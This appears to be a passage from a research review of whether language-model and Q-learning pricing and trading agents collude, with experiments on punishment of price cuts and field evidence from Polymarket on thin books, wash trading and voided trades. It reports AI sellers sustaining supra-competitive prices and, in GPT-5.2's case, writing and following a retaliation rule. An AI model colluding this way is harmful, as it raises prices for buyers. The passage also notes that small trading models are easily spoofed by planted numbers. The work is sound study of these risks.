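Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested an open 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in the pricing market. They ran ten sessions for each set-up. A session ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

Their prompt stated a discount factor as a number. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, and two with a factor of 0 settled at 1.47. More patient sellers therefore charged more, as theory predicts, although an instruction about patience had no effect for Fish and colleagues. This is probably because a factor of 0 means ignoring the future entirely, while the sentence Fish and colleagues added only expressed a preference for earlier profits.

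Prices were 10% above the competitive level when a patient seller faced an impatient one, and 7% above it when one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices. In a typical session of the second kind, the seller without the data stayed at 1.60 while the other undercut it at 1.55, because a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see.

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers and concluded that this breaks up collusion. They compared every market with a price of 1.47, which is the competitive price only for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price falls and the price that maximises joint profit rises. The table gives both prices, recalculated from the same demand formula.

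| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Price that maximises joint profit | Markup over 1.47 | Markup over the market's own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full cartel price of 2.00, though agents could also easily converge on that price because it is a round number. Four sellers kept as large a markup as two sellers did, despite covering much less of the distance to the cartel price. Five sellers never settled on a price, and the figure reported for them is the lowest price in the final period, so their average price was higher. Coordination gets harder as sellers are added, but it declines more slowly than the original figures suggest.

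### What a high price leaves open

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-5-mini, using five sessions for each set-up. Two patient sellers settled at 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and also far above the price a monopolist would choose. Their profit at that price is only 14% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 91% for the cartel at 1.80, so the higher price does not mean a stronger cartel.

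Pairing a patient GPT-5-mini seller with an impatient one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. If both sellers charged about 2.00, their joint profit was nearly 40% higher than at 2.31. Both buyers and sellers were better off with the mixed pair.

When the same model was instructed not to collude, prices fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. A seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit at that price, so a firm would soon remove such a prompt. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents' profits reflect expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a random entrant to the market had the largest effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt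 did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The studies differ in model, market and wording, so it is unclear which of these differences explains why the instruction's effect varied.

Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not identify how agents arrive at high prices. They correctly argue that buyers are harmed either way, but the cause matters for predicting what happens when conditions change. For example, a threat of retaliation loses its force near a known closing date, while a habit of charging round or high prices does not. Tran and Yu's smallest model charged more than a monopolist would while ignoring its rival, which shows that a high price may reflect neither a threat nor good judgement.

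Another possible cause is the models' training text. Calvano and colleagues published their market and its benchmark prices years ago. Keppo and colleagues used unfamiliar values in a preliminary test to rule out memorised answers, but used the standard ones in the main experiments. Fish and colleagues worry that models may learn collusive behaviour from published work on antitrust.

### Whether mixing models breaks coordination

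Real markets contain bots from different vendors, so Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum, and ran 20 sessions of 200 periods for each of 11 combinations, with a shortened version of the profit prompt.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

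On average, mixing models in a market made no significant difference to collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude, which followed its rivals' price cuts, were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling.

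Gemini raised the price for everyone but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five, which is a weak deterrent. By Lee's figures, a seller that cuts from the cartel price to 1.50 while the other three hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a period.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. Their sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets every customer, as with two bots offering the same Yes contract. In one set-up, the model sees all recent prices, including its rival's, and sets a price every period. In the other, it sees a summary of its own profits and assigns a probability to each possible price every 25 periods,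 and a program draws from those probabilities.

Two sellers that named a price every period could keep prices well above cost, while two that worked from summaries drifted towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, the seller that saw all prices set a high price, and the other, which could not see its rival's prices, learned to stay just below it. The high-priced seller occasionally cut its price to win back customers and then raised it again. This pattern can keep both sellers' prices above cost even though neither price settles.

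| Study | What differed between the agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Prompt | Prices stayed above the competitive level, and the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trade price between those of the two single-model markets |
| Keppo and colleagues | Patience | Markup fell from 22% to 10% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Access to the rival's past prices | Markup fell from 22% to 7% |
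| Keppo and colleagues | Language model and Q-learner | Markup of 2% to 8%, and prices never settled |
| Keppo and colleagues | 32 and 14 billion parameters | Markup of 21%, but prices took more than twice as long to settle |
| Lee | Vendor | No difference on average, but large differences between combinations |
| Bichler and colleagues | Connection to the market | Some pairs kept prices above cost with regular undercutting |

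Much of the disagreement comes from how the sellers differed in each study. When Keppo and colleagues paired two language models, they got the largest declines by giving one seller a reason to undercut, or by hiding the information it needed to respond to undercutting. Lee's sellers had the same goal and data and differed only in their model. Another vendor's model may compete more or less aggressively, so the effect of adding one depends on the model.

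Two of Keppo and colleagues' mixtures are also weak tests. One combines 32- and 14-billion-parameter models that are closely related, since both are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other combines a language model with a Q-learner that had trained only against other Q-learners. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's signals, but 1,000 periods are also far too few for a Q-learner to adjust to a new kind of rival.

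## Experiments: forced deviations as a test of enforcement

High prices alone cannot show whether agents enforce them, so Tran and Yu forced some agents to cheat and recorded how the other agents responded. They tested Q-learners, small language models they had trained, and thirteen prompted language models. They ran the tests in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market and in the Kyle market, usually with two competitors.

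### How the test works

Each test starts from a market that is already running.

1. The researchers copy the market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, one agent cheats for a single period. It makes either the most profitable move available that period or a conspicuous one, which in the pricing market is a 10% price cut.
3. Both versions of the market continue for several more periods with the same random draws, so that any difference between them comes from the cheating.
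4. The researchers compare the rival's behaviour and the cheat's total profit in the two versions.

In the earlier example, a seller that cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63 gains 0.039 in that period. If it returns to 1.81 in the next period just as its rival copies the cut, it earns only 0.230 in that period instead of 0.328. After discounting, the seller loses 0.054 overall, about a quarter of one period's competitive profit.

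That loss does not prove that the rival was punishing anyone, because a seller that considers only today's profit also matches part of a price cut. At these prices, it lowers its own price by about 43 cents for each dollar of the cut, which almost exactly cancels the gain from cheating. Tran and Yu therefore look mainly at whether the rival responds more strongly than such a seller would. In the Kyle market the baseline is zero, because each period brings a new asset and a trader that isn't punishing has no reason to change its orders.

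The experiments also included three kinds of checks. The first used placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rival or a seller told that only the current period counts. If a placebo produces the same prices, those prices are no evidence of collusion. The second changed the scale by multiplying all the money amounts by ten or changing the amount of uninformed trading. An equilibrium keeps its position between the competitive and cartel benchmarks when the scale changes, but a habit such as "charge 50 cents above cost" does not. The third checked that the test catches agents known to punish, including Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. When instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price, it lowered its price by $1.72 for each dollar of the cut, and the cut was unprofitable.

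Tran and Yu ran the test without any cheating. When they hosted the model on their own servers, the rival made identical choices in both versions 94% to 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's interface, which does not reliably repeat random draws, it did so 23% to 45% of the time. The results for OpenAI's commercial models are therefore noisier, though not biased in either direction.

### Q-learners

In the pricing market, Q-learners responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own price 1.3 times as far, and the rival's cut lost money. A Q-learner that ignored the future showed no clear response. This supports Calvano and colleagues' original finding, but the Q-learners also cut their prices by about as much after a rival *raised* its price. They respond to any departure from the usual prices, including one that would have helped both sellers.

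Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined this more closely in 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, with learning switched off after training. A single-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable plan an agent could follow against the partner's fixed table, allowing it to cheat again or anticipate its partner's response. That plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%.

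The two papers disagree mostly about whether to call this enforcement. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it makes the tested cheating unprofitable, whatever rule produced it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require the threat to deter the most profitable way of cheating available, which it doesn't. Their standard is the one in the theory of collusion, but it assumes that the cheating agent knows its partner's whole table and that the partner never learns anything new, neither of which would be true for a bot on an exchange.

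Their other tests matter more for bots that trade against unfamiliar rivals. When they paired agents from different training runs, the collusion index, measured on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also matched each agent with a scripted rival that cooperates until it is undercut and then competes forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods. Whatever had kept prices high was specific to agents that had trained together and did not carry over to a new market.

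In the Kyle market, Tran and Yu's Q-learners also traded less than competitors would, with an index of 0.86 based on orders. They could place orders of up to 1.5 times the largest competitive order, so the grid of allowed orders cannot explain their restraint, though it might in Dou and colleagues' simulations. When one agent cheated, its rival did not react, and the cheating agent gained 23% of a period's competitive profit.

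Further checks identified over-pruning as the cause. Agents that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by retaliation, traded even less, with an index of 1.24. Synchronous learners, which also update their estimates for orders they did not place, traded at about the competitive level. Even a Q-learner with no rival traded too little, and the shortfall grew with its learning rate.

Dou and colleagues found price triggers when uninformed trading was very light. In that setting, Tran and Yu detected a response to cheating, but it works out to about 2% of the cheating agent's increase in orders, and cheating was still slightly profitable. They used a learning rate of 0.15 where Dou and colleagues used 0.01, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that punishment in the trading game depends on the learner's settings.

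### What small language models learned in training

Tran and Yu's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), favours actions that earned more than their group's average. Each group is eight sessions with the same random draws, and the average is calculated separately for each period.

Suppose seven of the eight sessions match a price cut and the eighth starts a price war, which earns one unit more than each of the others over the rest of the session. The war gets a credit of +7/8 and each match gets −1/8, so the model becomes more likely to choose a price war. If all eight sessions match the cut, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

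Most of the training used the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, against one of three opponents: a copy of itself (self-play), a scripted seller that always charged what the model had charged in the previous period (tit-for-tat), or a scripted cheater. The cheater charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, undercut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. Only a price war could stop the undercutting, and the effect lasted just ten periods.

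After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and ran the forced-deviation test. The table gives results from the first run of each kind, including one in which they added price wars to the training. The cheat's gain is shown as a share of one period's competitive profit.

| Trained against | Price when paired with a copy | Rival's price cut per dollar of a 10% cut | Cheat's gain | Runs in which the copies enforced a high price |
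|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | $0.00 | −0.08 | none |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | $0.00 | +0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | $1.00 | −0.18 | 4 of 9 |
| The cheater, with price wars inserted | 2.00 | $1.00 | +0.23 | 1 of 4 |

Through self-play, the model learned to always charge its cost plus 0.50. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup had risen from 0.47 to 4.73. A trading model trained in the same way learned to order a quantity exactly equal to the value in its prompt. In a deep market, this gave it a collusion index of 1.18 and profits as high as a cartel's, but it placed the same orders when it traded alone.

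The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned that undercutting led to lower prices, so it never undercut. It had not learned to respond to a cut, because its training rival never made one first. Two copies of the model therefore charged 2.00 each, slightly more than a monopolist would, and either could have undercut the other without retaliation. Tran and Yu call such a model deterred.

The model trained against the cheater learned to match its rival's last price, because matching earned a high profit in the next period, when the cheater went back to the monopoly price. Two copies of this model also charged 2.00 and earned the same cartel-like profit, but now when one cut its price, the other made an equal cut. Nobody had trained the model to keep prices high against a copy of itself, but the rule it learned for taking advantage of a cheater also happened to punish cheating.

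Price records would not distinguish these two pairs, since all four sellers charged 2.00 nearly every period. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the test showed which one was enforcing the price. Cheating lost money against the model trained on the cheater and gained 0.40 against the other.

Enforcement was weak. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers benefit from charging slightly less. A 10% cut gained the seller 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and the rival's matching cut in the next period cost it 0.434. If the two sellers kept copying each other's last price, cheating would lose money only with a discount factor above 0.91. An event contract with a 10% chance of closing each round would have a discount factor of at most 0.90.

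The nine runs differed only in their random draws but ended very differently. In four, the copies enforced a high price, though two only narrowly passed the test. In three, they kept the price high but a 10% price cut was profitable. In the other two, they undercut each other down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Larger Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, enforced a high price in three of nine runs against the same cheater.

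### Why no model learned the price war

Matching the cheater's price did not stop the cheating; only a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own did. Such a price war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit but prevented cheating for ten periods. Over a 16-period session, answering every cheat with a price war earned 5% more than matching, but no language model learned to do this on its own.

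GRPO had little chance to reinforce wars because the model almost never tried one. In each of the nine runs, it chose a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to the cheater. The delay before a war's benefit arrived wasn't the obstacle. Tran and Yu calculated that a war early in a session would have earned about one period's competitive profit more than a match, enough for GRPO to reinforce it strongly. A larger model wouldn't have helped much, since untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters chose a war at most 1.5% of the time.

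Matching is easy to discover because the rival's last price is in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it. The prompt did not contain the price needed for a price war. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", a price low enough for a war, most of the trained models opened at exactly 1.34 even though nobody had cheated. They copied the number without connecting it to cheating. Such small models may also be easy to spoof, since a false order puts a number in front of a trader that reads the order book.

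Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a cheat with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, price wars came to make up 30% to 58% of the model's own answers to a cheat. Wars had no such effect when the model fought them but the researchers left them out of the training update. In three of the four runs, however, the model fought only in situations like those where the wars had been inserted, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. Two copies that had settled at 2.00 still answered a 10% cut with only a single matching cut.

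Q-learners, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With a similar amount, they found it in only one run of 50. The language models therefore missed the price war because of how they explore. A firm that trained them for much longer, or included examples of price wars in the training data, might get a different result.

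### Prompted traders and market depth

Prompted language models showed no sign of punishing each other in the Kyle market. In the 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders, no response was clearly above zero. Across all 140 tests of language-model traders that had no instruction to punish, including some trained ones, two responses were clearly above zero, about what chance would produce. The typical test with visible orders could detect a response of 0.06 per unit of value, well below the 0.34 by which traders raised their orders when told to punish.

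Some of these traders still scored like a cartel because they ignored market depth. Tran and Yu measure depth, *s*, as the standard deviation of uninformed orders divided by the standard deviation of the asset's value. As in Kyle's solution, the best order grows in proportion to *s*. Models without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted their orders. Trading alone, Qwen3-8B ordered 0.66 per unit of value when *s* was 0.5 and 0.82 when *s* was 2, while the best orders were 0.5 and 2.

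Suppose that each of I traders always orders *b* per unit of value, whatever the depth. With price impact fixed at its competitive level, the collusion index is

index = [2I/(I − 1)] × (1 − √I × b/s)

For two traders this becomes 4 × (1 − 1.414 × b/s). Tran and Yu fit Qwen3-8B's behaviour with a constant *b* of 0.88, which gives 4 × (1 − 2.49) = −5.96 in the thin market and 4 × (1 − 0.62) = 1.51 in the deep one.

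| | Thin market (s = 0.5) | Deep market (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive order per unit of value | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Cartel order per unit of value | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Order under the fixed rule | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Index from the formula | −5.96 | 1.51 |
| Index measured for two Qwen3-8B traders | −5.10 | 1.37 |
| Measured profit, as a multiple of competitive profit | −4.46 | 0.95 |

The same two traders appear to compete hard in the thin market, where they bought so much that they pushed the price past the asset's value and lost money. In the deep market, they appear to hold back more than a cartel would, and they earned slightly less than competitors would. The pattern held across four versions of the prompt and with a market maker that adjusted its prices to the traders' orders. Telling the models the exact price rule barely helped.

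Reasoning models did adjust to depth. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, placed the competitive order almost exactly, whether alone or with one or two rivals. GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, traded about half of what it would have traded alone, however many rivals it had. With one rival, this put its index at 1.21 in the thin market and 1.39 in the deep one, which looks like a cartel. But its rival did not respond to cheating, which tended to be profitable.

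Letting the traders talk did not make them a cartel either. Two Qwen3-8B traders could send each other a short message every period. Of the messages that did not call the asset worthless, about 80% proposed acting together, but no trader threatened the other or responded to cheating. Many messages proposed buying together, as in "Let's coordinate on buying", which is the opposite of what a cartel of informed buyers should do. The two traders traded even more heavily than before and lost more money.

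### GPT-5.2 and price cuts

Prompted sellers in the pricing market mostly failed the test as well. Six open models charged prices from slightly above the competitive price to far above the monopoly price, and multiplying the currency by ten changed nearly all of their scores. Only Qwen3-32B responded to a price cut more strongly than a seller who ignores the future would. Its response was just as strong when the prompt told it to ignore the future, so the response can't have been a threat.

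Tran and Yu also repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with newer models, including gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt said that only the current period mattered, gpt-oss-20b had no reason to punish its rival, yet its prices followed the rival's previous price twice as strongly as GPT-4's had. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so nobody has established whether a threat of punishment kept its prices high.

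GPT-5.2 was the exception. With a high level of reasoning, it lowered its price by $1.01 for each dollar of a rival's 10% cut, whereas a seller that ignores the future would lower its price by 37 cents. Part of the cut persisted for several periods. In its notes, the model described its rule as matching a rival's cut in the next round without going below it. Under this rule, a cut wins customers for only one period.

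To find out whether this was a habit, Tran and Yu returned to a session in which both sellers had settled at 1.81. They kept the prices and the notes, including the instruction to match cuts, but told the model to maximise profit in the current period only. Its response to a cut fell to about 40 cents for each dollar of the cut. The model followed its own written rule only when future profit counted, as it should if the rule works as a threat. This also means one sentence in the prompt can switch the punishment off.

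Punishment did not reliably lead to high profits. Only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, one settled well above the monopoly price, and the others ended low, uneven or still falling. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the margin of error includes zero gain. The researchers picked the two cartel-like sessions for closer tests after seeing their prices, so those tests show what GPT-5.2 can do once prices are cartel-like, but not how often it reaches such prices. It is also unclear whether the punishment comes from the model or its notes, because gpt-oss-20b did not punish with the same set-up and reasoning effort.

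Mentions of price wars were a poor predictor of behaviour. Price wars or retaliation appeared in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses, and it did retaliate. They appeared in up to 16% of the open models' responses, but those models did not retaliate.

### Anonymous markets, larger groups and real ones

Tran and Yu told two Qwen3-8B traders to hold back together, and each to trade heavily if the other broke the agreement. They did so when each could see the other's orders. When each saw only the total of all orders, as in an anonymous market, their response to cheating fell from 0.34 to 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Uninformed orders also repeatedly set off false alarms, so the traders together ordered about 0.97 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70. Since these agents failed even with explicit instructions to punish, agents without them are unlikely to succeed under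 the same conditions.

The simulated Kyle market has no order book, though, and every trader acts once per period at a single price. On an event exchange, everyone can immediately see when a market maker narrows its quotes, even if they can't see who it is. The pricing market may be the better comparison for bots that post quotes, and the Kyle market for bots that trade on information.

Nearly all the forced deviations involved two competitors. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) applied a similar test to a larger group of bidding agents in a simulated electricity market. In one scenario, when one agent deviated, the others changed their bids, which reduced its gain, and then returned to their earlier strategies. In a second, two agents reacted strongly while another hardly changed its bids. In a third, with higher demand, no agent responded effectively and the deviating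 agent kept its gain. Three selected scenarios can't show how common punishment is, but they do show that it can occur among more than two learning agents and that some agents may leave the punishing to others.

Tran and Yu's test lasts one period, so it would miss an agent that tolerates a single cut and punishes only persistent undercutting. It also gives little evidence about how a known closing date affects behaviour. Theory predicts that sellers will undercut in the last few periods, when they have little future profit to lose. The trained models practised in 16-period sessions and could see the period number, yet none learned to do this. Small models may not have learned to use that information.

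The selection of models is narrow too. The trained models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the commercial ones all come from OpenAI. Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort only in the pricing market, and they ran GPT-5.5 at low effort in the Kyle market. They did not test agents that can use tools.

A firm could run the same test on its own bot in a simulated copy of the market before connecting it to an exchange. An outsider cannot copy Kalshi or Polymarket, or the programs that trade there. Tran and Yu suggest comparing deviations across similar markets instead, and expect the results to be less precise.

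## Field records: order books and enforcement on real event markets

Records from real event markets show how thin the order books are and which kinds of misleading trading already happen there. Most of this evidence comes from Polymarket's offshore exchange, whose trades anyone can read on the blockchain. Kalshi keeps its trades in its own ledger, so outsiders know much less about who trades there.

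### Thin order books

Dubach used an archive of Polymarket's public order book feed that covers 52 days, from 21 February to 15 April 2026, and contains about 30 billion events in 385,198 markets. For 28 of those days, he added the blockchain's record of 255 million trades. He studied 600 markets, made up of the 100 with the highest volume and 500 drawn at random from those with enough trades. He fixed the selection rule before computing any results, so he could not choose markets to suit a conclusion. Crypto contracts make up 58% of the sample and sports 24%, so it provides little evidence about political markets.

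The table gives the median spread for each band of average contract price. Dubach reports the spread as a share of the price, and the last column converts it to cents at the middle of each band.

| Average price | Markets | Spread as a share of the price | Approximate spread in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10¢ | 33 | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| 10–20¢ | 18 | 13.4% | 2.0 |
| 20–30¢ | 18 | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| 30–40¢ | 21 | 25.8% | 9.0 |
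| 40–50¢ | 184 | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| 50–60¢ | 214 | 4.0% | 2.2 |
| 60–70¢ | 27 | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| 70–80¢ | 12 | 4.3% | 3.2 |
| 80–90¢ | 15 | 2.2% | 1.9 |
| 90–100¢ | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

In cents, the spread on the cheapest contracts is among the narrowest, although Dubach reads the first rows as a premium on long shots. A Yes contract at 5 cents and a No contract at 95 cents are two sides of the same market, but a one-cent spread is 20% of the first price and about 1% of the second. Buyers of long shots do pay a large share of their stake in trading costs, but the figures are weak evidence that market makers charge extra for long shots, whether for bearing risk or by colluding. The 30–40 cent row is unusual. In a quarter of its 21 markets the spread exceeded 78% of the price, or roughly 27 cents, so their order books were nearly empty.

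Even the ordinary two-cent gap is large by the standards of other markets. A buyer who takes the best offer on a contract near 50 cents pays about 2% more than the midpoint, compared with less than 0.1% for heavily traded US shares.

The quantity on offer is spread almost evenly across the ten best price levels. Each level after the best holds roughly 8% to 10% of the total, and only 9% of markets have more than half of it at the best price. Large orders a few cents from the best price are therefore normal on Polymarket, and a false bid placed there would not stand out by its position alone.

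Trading is much more concentrated than the listings. In one week, a single market accounted for two-thirds of the volume of the 100 largest. Dubach also compared order-book depth across markets. His estimates imply that a market with twice the volume has about 33% more depth, and one that has been open twice as long has about 17% more. After adjusting for volume, age, price and subject, he found that markets close to their end date were no thinner than others. Because he compared different markets at one moment, he could not tell whether a given contract's book empties as its close approaches.

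In a tenth of the markets, market making was as concentrated as if eight or fewer wallets had shared it equally, and one firm can run many wallets. Qin and Yang (2026) found in *Polymarket-v1 Database* that, across all markets combined, 1% of the wallets that provided quotes, about 12,400 of them, handled 84% of market-making volume. The same accounts therefore meet in many contracts. In principle, they could respond to cheating in one contract by competing hard in another.

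### Price impact and forecast errors

Measuring price impact requires knowing whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Polymarket's feed mostly reports changes in the quantity at each price. If 250 contracts disappear from the bids at 59 cents, someone may have sold into them or their owner may have cancelled. Dubach guessed the direction of trades from these changes and checked the guesses against the blockchain, which records who took whose offer. The guesses were right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 81% for similar methods on Nasdaq.

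If the mistakes were random, price impact estimated from such guesses would be about 18% of its true size. The actual mistakes did more damage, giving the estimate the wrong sign in 60% of the markets Dubach could compare in one week and in 43% the following week. A live bot may do better by using the separate message that the feed sends after each trade, which he did not test. Even with the correct directions, his estimates of price impact were unstable, and on noisy markets they varied by orders of magnitude depending on how often he sampled the price.

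Qin and Yang's archive contains every trade on the first version of Polymarket's exchange contract, from November 2022 to April 2026. It has 1.2 billion records across 1.3 million markets, and each record includes the trade's true direction. For 6,223 markets with enough trading, they separated the part of each price move that lasted from the part that faded. In the median market, a typical surge of buying or selling moved the price by 0.15 cents permanently and about 0.18 cents temporarily. Their estimates broke down in the thinnest markets, so the average permanent effect was about 45 times the median.

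The typical market seems to have become cheaper to trade in small amounts, and its price easier to move. Qin and Yang's median estimate implies a gap between buying and selling prices of about 3 cents in 2022, 1.3 cents in 2025 and 1.6 cents in early 2026. Over the same years, the median price movement per dollar traded rose more than tenfold, which is consistent with the exchange having added many small markets. But their other measure of price impact hardly changed, so the evidence that markets have become thinner is mixed.

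Fees may have thinned the books further. In January 2026, Polymarket began charging traders who accept an existing offer in crypto markets, and it extended the fee to other subjects in February and March. Qin and Yang compare categories before and after the change and estimate that the fee raised the cost of trading against the book by about 0.8 cents per contract, an increase larger than the typical cost beforehand. They suggest that casual traders left and that market makers protected themselves against the better-informed traders who stayed. They warn that their margins of error are implausibly small, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

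Qin and Yang measured forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the price and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a price of 70 cents scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, and a price stuck at 50 cents always scores 0.25. In 1,019 resolved markets, forecasts were worse where trading was more one-sided. They were better where spreads were wider, by about 0.04 for each extra cent of cost. Qin and Yang's explanation is that wide spreads keep casual traders out of niche markets, which leaves specialists to set the price, but they did not test this. A comparison between markets also cannot show that widening the spread of any one market would improve its forecast. Their measure of one-sided trading is available for only three of eight subject categories.

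Across about 238 million Polymarket trades, contracts in every ten-cent price band paid out within one cent of their price on average. Contracts below 40 cents paid slightly less than they cost, and more expensive ones paid slightly more. Informed bots that held back would push prices in this direction, but racetrack bettors produced the same slight pattern long before trading bots existed. In the earlier cartel example, a contract worth 70 cents sold for 60, whereas Polymarket contracts that traded at 60 to 70 cents were too cheap by only about half a cent. Restraint on the scale of the cartel example therefore can't have been common across Polymarket, although these averages could hide it in individual thinly traded contracts.

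### Trading with oneself

The best-documented misleading conduct on an event market is wash trading, in which one person or group trades with itself to make a market look busier. US law prohibits it. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much wash trading took place on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025.

Wash traders and honest market makers both close their positions quickly, but wash traders deal mostly with each other. Sirolly and colleagues first score each wallet by how consistently it closes its positions. They then repeatedly replace each score with a weighted average of the wallet's starting score and the current scores of the wallets it trades with, until the scores settle.

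In a hypothetical case with equal weights, two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with scores of 1 and stay there. A market maker starts at 0.95, and its customers, who mostly hold their contracts to the end, start at 0.10. After averaging, the market maker's score is about 0.67 and its customers' scores are 0.38. The method flags a trade only when both wallets' scores are high enough, so it does not flag the market maker's trades with these customers.

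By this method, nearly 25% of all volume looked like wash trading, and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets were involved. The suspect share of weekly volume reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets, and 3% in crypto markets. According to Sirolly and colleagues, conditions on Polymarket favoured wash trading because the platform did not check identities or charge fees, and many users expected it to hand out a new cryptocurrency in proportion to past activity.

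Sirolly and colleagues stress that nobody can confirm these figures trade by trade. They did find supporting evidence in direct transfers between flagged wallets and in shared display names, which linked some clusters of tens of thousands of wallets. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared that November, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

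Cruder methods find far less. Dubach counted only wallets that traded with themselves or reversed a trade with the same partner within minutes, and got a median of 1% per market in early 2026, with a maximum of 22%. Qin and Yang looked for closed loops of up to five trades and found a median of zero, with a measure they say nobody has validated. Sirolly and colleagues tried an existing loop-based method on their own data, and it missed much of what the network method flagged. The studies also cover different periods, and the 2026 fees made trading with oneself expensive. The 25% figure therefore describes Polymarket up to October 2025 and may be too high for the market today.

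Wash trading inflates volume, which people and programs use to judge how seriously to take a price, rather than distorting the order book as spoofing does. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past day, so false volume also draws attention to a contract. A language-model agent that treats volume as a measure of how many people stand behind a forecast could be misled in the same way.

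### Trades that never settled

Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and settles them on the blockchain a few seconds later, so a trade can still fail after both sides have been told it is complete. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, counted 2,037,304 failed settlements in the year to 15 August 2026. They attribute 994,196 of these to traders who deliberately voided a trade they had already made.

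Those traders mostly voided losing trades. They would have lost a net $103.7 million, or 73 cents for every dollar at stake, if the cancelled orders had settled. Accidental failures would hit winning and losing trades about equally, so a loss on that scale is strong evidence of intent. The counterparties lost the gains they were due, and people who had acted on the reported trade were left with an unplanned position. Shen and colleagues think the most exposed are arbitrage bots, market-making bots and AI agents that act on a match before it settles. They advise treating a reported trade as provisional until the blockchain confirms it.

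Chen, Long and Su (2026), in *Ghost-Filled Orders*, found a similar pattern in 1.8 million failures between August 2025 and May 2026. They put the avoided losses at more than $61 million, a smaller total than the first team's, but they covered a shorter period and counted only two kinds of highly suspicious cases. They also tested three other blockchain-based prediction markets and found all of them vulnerable.

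Polymarket has responded with two upgrades. On 28 April 2026 it replaced its exchange contracts, which removed one of the four methods in use. Cancellations then surged, and during the worst hour, on 4 May, 24.3% of settlements failed. Polymarket next moved users' money into wallets that prevent withdrawals before a trade settles, and blacklisted accounts that were still cancelling. Shen and colleagues report that failures continue because the delay between matching and settlement remains.

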